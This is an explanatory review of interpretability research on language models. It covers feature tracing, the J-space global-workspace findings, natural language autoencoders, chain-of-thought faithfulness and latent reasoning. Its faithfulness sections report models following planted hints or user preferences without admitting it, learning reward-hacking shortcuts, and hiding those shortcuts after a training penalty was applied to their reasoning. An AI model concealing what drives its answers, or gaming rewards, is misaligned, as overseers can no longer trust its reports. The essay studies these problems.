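Litman's results show that a mechanism found at one setting may sit partly in different layers at another, even when every weight is the same. They give little support for the idea that a stronger player thinks further ahead, because checkmates in three moves did not shift more than checkmates in one, although Litman notes that people plan more deeply as they gain expertise.

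### How much of a network's behaviour do these mechanisms explain?

Researchers have had the most success on tasks with definite right answers and a known structure that they can compare with the network's features. Addition is unusually convenient because Ameisen and colleagues could chart how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Without these charts, they made many mistakes in labeling features. For example, when they had only examples of text, they mistook the feature that combines 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be even less reliable on subjects where nobody can make a complete chart.

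A model can also use different features to predict the same word in different contexts. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with the word "during", but no feature was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, so the researchers had to group features by hand to describe what the model was doing.

Researchers have explained a much smaller share of behaviour in larger, more general networks than in small, specialised ones. The figures below measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

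| Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-face network | Variation in the output scores that the five waves account for | 95% |
| An 18-layer language model | Cases in which the imitation built from features picks the same next word | About 50% |
| The same model | Error in rebuilding what its layers compute | About 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error in rebuilding what its layers compute | 21.7% |
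| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |

The 50% figure comes from a fairly demanding test, which left out words the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. The one-quarter figure is the researchers' impression. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they chose those cases because they had worked. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a single graph took a few hours, even for prompts only tens of words long.

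The failures do not show that the other judgments have no parts, because in many of them the tool examined the wrong place in the model, as it did with the question about the Second World War. When Ameisen and colleagues investigated that case by hand, they found three features that seemed to respond to whichever option was correct. Interventions showed that the model's answer depended heavily on them.

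## Which of its own computations can a language model report?

Claude misdescribed how it had added two numbers, but it may still be able to report other parts of its computation. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can usually report what they are attending to, and Claude seems to have a similar division between what it can and can't report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that Claude can put a small part of its activations into words and reason with it, but that most of its computation happens outside this part.

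### Global workspace theory

The Anthropic researchers took their main idea from neuroscience. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. On his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. A driver who consciously notices a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger or remember it later. The workspace holds very little at once, which would explain why people absorbed in one task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

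Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped turn this into a theory about brain cells. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes ignition, a typical sign of entry into the workspace. A stimulus too weak to notice briefly activates a few specialised circuits, while one just strong enough to notice sets off sudden, widespread activity about a quarter of a second later.

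The word "conscious" can mean two things. Information is access conscious if a system can use it freely for reasoning, action and report. A state is phenomenally conscious if being in it feels like something, as being in pain does. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995 because he thought researchers were measuring access consciousness and claiming to explain phenomenal consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude only for access consciousness, and they take no position on whether it feels anything.

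### The Jacobian lens

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates, and the final version of the list determines the next token (a word or piece of a word). Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words an activation in a middle layer disposes the model to say, either immediately or later on. They worked this out by calculating how a tiny change to the activation would affect the final layer:

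$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with the subscript *ℓ*, *t* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and the *h* above it is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The fraction stands for a large table, called a Jacobian, of how much each number in the final list changes when each number in the earlier list changes slightly. The 𝔼 means that they averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation, they multiply it by the average table and apply the model's own last step:

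$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm function rescales the list, *W_U* turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by probability.

The averaging matters because an activation can have side effects that depend on the context. In a question about legs, a pattern that stands for "spider" may also make the model more likely to say "eight". Most passages are not about legs, so averaging over many of them largely removes that effect and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

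Researchers train an older method, the tuned lens, to predict the model's final output from a middle layer, so it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. On a question that required Claude to think of Mars and then give the planet's colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first and "red" later.

The lens provides one pattern per token at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of these patterns could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of a few patterns, usually at most 25, with no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. It is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can give something outside it. They split each activation into the nearest point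 in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

The lens gives meaningful lists of words only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and later ones are mainly predictions of the next token.

### Reasoning with words that the model doesn't say

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before Claude answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude said "Rugby". This mostly confirms that the lens works as designed, since they chose the patterns for their effect on what the model says.

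More surprisingly, the same patterns take part in silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appeared on the lens's list in the middle layers, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

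These swaps might have worked only because the spider pattern contains a little of the pattern for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it computed "8".

The model can also use one pattern to answer several kinds of question. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave the capital, language or continent of China, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as number words were.

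This leaves open whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's pattern without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about that concept. They then split each pattern into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming what it thought of: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
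|---|---|---|
| The lens's own pattern for the word | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because later layers can work out a concept from the rest of the activation and write it back into the J-space. Holding the relevant J-space values fixed prevents this, and it reduced the success rate on two-step questions from 28% to 6%. The J-space part made up about 10% to 15% of the patterns in those questions but accounted for most of their effect on the answer.

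The lens also showed intermediate results in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. But the lens did not show how the model had added 4 and 17. People doing mental arithmetic can likewise report intermediate results without being able to say how they arrived at each one. So even if Claude could read out its J-space perfectly, it might list its intermediate results correctly and still be wrong about its method. Dehaene and Naccache draw a similar comparison with Claude's mistaken account of addition, though they say researchers have not yet documented it well enough.

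### Automatic and flexible tasks

According to global workspace theory, practised skills can run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave the model four kinds of task:

- Asked to name the language, it said French.
- Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
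- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage changed language partway through, it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four, but the model used that representation only to name the language or to answer a further question about it. It must have used information from outside the J-space to continue writing in Spanish.

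Sometimes the information isn't in the J-space. To continue a text with lines of equal length, a model has to track how many characters it has written on each line. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared on the lens's lists, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text and Claude answered 46. The same replacement now changed its answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

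This pattern fits Ericsson and Simon's argument that practice removes intermediate steps from what people can report. But a question was enough to bring the line length into Claude's J-space, whereas asking Anand about a move did not give him the reasons for it. So if a model normally uses some information without reporting it, that is weak evidence that it couldn't report the information if asked.

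Gurnee and colleagues then removed most of the J-space at once. At every position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten strongest J-space patterns, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They compared the results on 14 tasks:

- Five tasks barely suffered, even when they deleted patterns across the widest band. These were multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
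- On seven tasks, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. These were two-step questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero.
- The last two used the same school maths problems. The model did much better if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly.

The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible thinking and that automatic tasks don't need it. The results also fit a less interesting explanation, which is that deleting patterns that dispose a model to say things might simply make it worse at finding words. In all five tasks that survived the deletion, the model chose between options or copied from a text, while in the seven that suffered it had to produce its own answer. Trouble finding words can't fully explain the results, because maths with written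 working requires many words and held up fairly well, as did ordinary text prediction. A fairer comparison would test the same two-step questions with and without a list of options.

The term "automatic" is also somewhat circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but they can't predict which tasks will need it. Until someone can, the distinction describes their results better than it explains them.

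### What the lens misses

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions to a model in other text, shows up as two separate words, and more complicated ideas may not show up at all. The lists also don't show how concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or about something else with eight legs. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They warn that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as the handling of line breaks does.

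A model may also not report something that it could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced its answer to begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent in the J-space, but in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for that option. When they forced it to misstate a fact or someone else's preference, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

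### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels between J-space and the brain's workspace, including that both make up a small share of total activity and have wide influence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as ordinary patterns.

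They were less sure about two other signs of a workspace, ignition and capacity, so Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments. To test for ignition, the researchers blended the input for two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers the activation followed the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. As for capacity, the J-space typically holds about 25 active patterns, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. But many of those patterns are related, such as "whale" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, and just one or two in any single layer.

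Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was told to name either the country visited or a different country. Deleting "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when told to avoid it. People similarly need conscious control to hold back an obvious answer.

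Important differences remain. In the brain, signals circulate between regions and can sustain a thought, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each token and has to write something down to continue. Claude also has no body, and its connections don't change as a result of a conversation. (Dehaene acknowledges that he used Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary.)

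Other experts were more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some of Claude's representations have a privileged role. They are not convinced that these representations form a single system, and nobody has found the separate specialised processors that the theory describes. They also point out that the lens selects patterns with large effects, so the patterns' wide influence may partly result from that selection.

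The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. According to the summary in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany being able to report something. That is a reasonable complaint about the name, and it explains the soccer experiment well enough, but not the Spanish one. Continuing a passage also means producing words, so the researchers' method of choosing patterns did not guarantee that a swap would change the language Claude named without changing the language it wrote in.

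Neel Nanda, who worked on the clock-face network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports in his commentary that several worked, though some effects were weak. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so Qwen may have relied on a shortcut, such as a general "Frenchness" that leads to both France and Paris. Most of the evidence that the J-space carries reasoning still comes from Anthropic's models.

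Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it. He also suggests how training could produce one. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be useful. Many parts of the network may need "basketball" later, so it helps if they all use the same pattern for it. Any shared pattern would work, but many of these parts eventually lead the model to output the word. Over many small adjustments, training may therefore move the shared pattern towards the one that produces "basketball".

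If he is right, the J-space is a by-product of training a network to predict words efficiently. That would weaken comparisons with consciousness, but the J-space would be no less real or useful, since everything a network learns is a product of training.

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted J-space patterns while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, its language became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when Claude described how a person felt on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, but none of this settles whether Claude has experiences.

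Dehaene and Naccache think that access is all there is to consciousness, so they count the results as evidence of some degree of consciousness. Butlin and his colleagues remain highly uncertain, partly because phenomenal consciousness might require a living body. Further measurements of access can't resolve that disagreement. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, points out that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

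### Turning activations into sentences

Two months before the J-space paper, another team at Anthropic published a method that describes activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error:

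$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *V*(*h*) is the verbalizer's description, and *R* turns the description back into an activation. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer to *h*.

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and copies of the model that started from scratch produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text that the original model had read. During later training, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. A reconstruction score of 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect. The score was between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 by the end of training.

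Even a description with a good score can leave out much of what drives the answer. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations but has a large effect on its reasoning, so a description could recover 80% of the variation and still miss much of the J-space.

Interventions test the descriptions more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked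 only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, the description had captured something that influenced the rhyme.

### Is a readable description a true one?

Some descriptions contain false claims. For example, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, the verbalizer's description might include a king whom the text never named. The reward may encourage such mistakes, because the wrong king's name can still help the reconstructor recover an activation about the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions in the text.

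Claims about what the model suspects are much harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can read. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. They did this more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often once the researchers had made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate. However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and it might recognise from the activation that a text resembles a test even if Claude had not concluded this.

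A description is more useful when it points to something that researchers can check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case Claude replied in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's first language as Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when researchers replaced the word with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English alongside answers still in the original language. They could confirm this fault by reading the data, whether or not Claude had represented the user as a native Russian speaker.

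## Do written reasoning steps show how a model reached its answer?

A language model that writes out a chain of thought seems to list the steps that led to its choice, which Anand could not do. The text may be working that the model needs to reach its answer, as most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. Or it may be a made-up explanation of an answer the model reached in some other way, like the working a pupil invents after copying a neighbour's answer.

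Written working can help because a model gets only one pass through its layers for each token, but it can read back an intermediate result that it has written down and continue from there. (This is probably why maths with written working depended less on Claude's J-space.)

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer.

### Removing and changing steps

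If a model needs its written steps, its answer should change when someone removes or alters them. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut Claude models' chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham's team found that the answers depended heavily on the written steps for some tasks and much less for others.

They also found that larger models tended to depend less on their written steps, perhaps because a more capable model can solve the same problem without them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, cites later evidence that models depend more on these steps when a problem demands more computation and when developers have trained them specifically for reasoning, and that size is not what matters.

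Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models to write out their reasoning on logic puzzles, then cut that reasoning short. The models needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning before their answers settled.

That shows the models needed to write something, but exactly what they wrote may not have mattered. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) points out that longer text also gives a model more rounds of computation, which can help regardless of its content. A better test keeps the length the same, changes the content of one step, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

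*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, telling it to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein. The reason given was either mild (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name) or outrageous (the model hated humans). As the title indicates, the insertions influenced the answers, but the models did not admit it. So the content of a chain of thought can affect the answer even when the model's later explanation leaves it out.

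### Planting a hint

The other main test resembles Maier's experiment with the swinging cord. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A", and in others they suggested an answer. These hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

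Those models weren't specially trained to reason before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. The researchers also trained models in situations where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but in most of these situations they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

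Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it had apparently changed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied much more with the kind of hint than with model size, which made little difference.

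| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

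These figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit and his standard for counting a hint as acknowledged was looser. The version of the model may also have changed.

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as admitting a hint's influence. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. A model can write that a professor favours B and then argue for B as though the professor were irrelevant, and it is debatable whether that counts as admitting the influence.

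A model may also fail to mention a hint because the hint didn't influence its answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model might have switched to the hinted answer by chance. This was probably uncommon, because a sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, produced just 186 switches. But a similar number of chance switches would be a sizeable part of the 650 in the first row, so the true rate of mentioning that hint could be noticeably higher than 35.5%.

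The models still mentioned the hint far more often in their chains of thought (about 87.5%, by a rough keyword count) than in their final answers (28.6%). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though final answers are short and leave out most of the working anyway.

Commercial models often followed wrong hints on medical questions without mentioning them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT followed the hints 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

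Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The model then gives reasons for both answers, and at least one set of reasons must be wrong.

### Preferences that the model has to infer

A model working as an agent often gets information from emails or files instead of the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the model's written reasoning. The researchers gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material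 such as chat messages, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

The researchers counted how often answers that matched the user's leanings came with a statement that the model had decided to tailor them. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the model had to infer the preference than when it was stated outright, and less common when the preference came through a tool than in a user message. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

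Telling the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring on seven models. On four of those, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

Some of the apparent tailoring may be coincidence. Each question came with evidence for opposite leanings, so a model that ignored the evidence and always took a side would match it about half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model had not taken a firm side without the evidence, but they could not tell which individual answers the evidence had changed. If evidence from tools had less influence, more of the matches would be coincidences with no tailoring to report, which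 could explain part of the gap.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed the user's leanings. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Reading the chain of thought added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the evidence came through a tool.

### What happens when training penalises the written reasoning

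Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that developers at Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts it took, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would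 have thought the training was reducing its shortcuts.

This small run did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this case as an example of why.

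Anthropic and OpenAI also report that their newer models do more without writing it down. Readers can't check steps that a model doesn't write down, but shorter chains of thought aren't necessarily less faithful. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest chains of thought and had the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints, while the model that wrote the most ranked tenth of 12.

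### Models that reason without writing

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, reason without writing their steps down. An ordinary model turns its final activation into a token and reads that token back before producing the next one. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the activation back in for a set number of steps before it starts to write. This takes less computation than writing long explanations, and an activation can carry more information than a single token.

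Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, using small language models with six latent steps. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers when they removed every latent step. The models evidently didn't need the steps for these puzzles, although earlier researchers had suggested that the steps let a model explore many lines of reasoning at once.

The models did need some of their latent steps for school arithmetic. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted the activations at each latent step into a list of likely tokens, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the same order as they would in written working.

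The researchers found a complete set of expected steps in 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, if they accepted alternative solutions and numbers taken from the question. They found a complete set in 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Steps borrowed from unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the lists were not broad enough to fit just any solution. But both designs learn from correct written solutions, and a model that developed latent reasoning on its own might be much harder to read.

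Finding the expected numbers also doesn't prove that the model uses them. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this with interventions on a small CODI model. Its task was to start with a number and repeatedly multiply by the next number in a list, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The researchers could read the intermediate result from the latent steps on two-step problems, such as one with the numbers 7, 3 and 10, where the intermediate result is 22 and the answer is 21. They then changed an earlier number in the input, which made the model answer incorrectly, and restored activations from the original run. Restoring them at the start of the latent reasoning could bring back the right answer every time. Information from the last number in the list instead went almost directly to the point where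 the model answers.

The model also represented both intermediate results in three-step problems. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. This may be because the model didn't need the others. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 can give only five different results, so 2, 7, 12 and 22 all lead to the same answer and the model can ignore much of what came before. If the divisor is a prime number, multiplying by any whole number that isn't a multiple of it loses no information. When Liang and Pan switched to prime divisors, accuracy fell and the readable steps weakened or disappeared.

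Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary language model that solved 61% of 500 school maths problems. They classified 81.6% of its correct answers as coming from unstable or inconsistent computation.

This is weak evidence, because the classification depends on an odd score that Sahoo and colleagues devised. One part of the score checks whether the number of layers where activations change most fits the number of steps in the problem. But those layers are defined as the top quarter, so there are always seven of them in the 28-layer model, however hard the problem is. Sahoo and colleagues also report that correct answers had higher scores on average than wrong ones, but that the score correlated negatively with correctness, which is impossible if both results describe the same answers.

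### When written steps count as a decomposition

Written reasoning breaks a judgment into steps only to the extent that the answer depends on those steps. On hard enough problems, models get different answers without their written steps, so *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* goes too far when it concludes that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning.

Wang is more moderate. He thinks researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens mainly in the activations, but he accepts exceptions where the written steps are essential to the result. Qing Lyu and colleagues built a clear example, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. The program produces the answer, and readers can follow it line by line. But this works only for problems that a program can express, and the program doesn't show how the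 model chose those lines.

Even when a model needs a chain of thought in ordinary language to reach its answer, the text doesn't show how the model carried out each step, and it may leave out something that affected the answer. Claude did not write down its diagnosis of preeclampsia before suggesting a question about the patient's vision, though interventions showed that the suggestion depended on that diagnosis. If it had written "this looks like preeclampsia", it would have named a real step, but a reader still wouldn't know how it had recognised the condition or whether something it left out had decided the answer.

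## Can a trained network ever be fully explained?

A chain of thought doesn't show how a model carried out each step, so a full explanation has to come from inside the network. People would have to be able to follow it, which they can't do with the weights alone, and it would have to be accurate for every input and every intermediate step. There are at least four obstacles to such an explanation, and only some are obstacles in principle.

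| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Practical or one of principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Different explanations pass the same tests | Largely practical, because better tests can rule some out |
| Completeness | The tools leave part of the activations unexplained | Practical, as far as anyone knows |
| Length | An explanation that is too short gets some input wrong | One of principle, but only for exact explanations |
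| Search | Finding the best explanation takes too long | Probably one of principle in the worst case, unknown for real networks |

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first good one.

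There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Explaining a network that computes XOR means identifying which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step. Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

One way to explain a trained network is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and work out what each of its neurons does. One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

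The other way is to start with a method and look for neurons that match its steps. Researchers test a match by using activation patching and checking whether the output changes as the method predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate methods and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each method.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with methods. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, which might be a good sign for large models that learn many tasks. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

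These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a useless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only in trivial ways. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they kept only the simplest.

A circuit that works alone also may not show what the whole network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron gives the right output without the other, so there are two equally simple circuits. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but anyone who thought that only B mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, so the network must use both.

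More kinds of intervention can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so this part of the problem is practical. It may still be hard, because nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidates in a large network. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed tests that used interventions of this sort.

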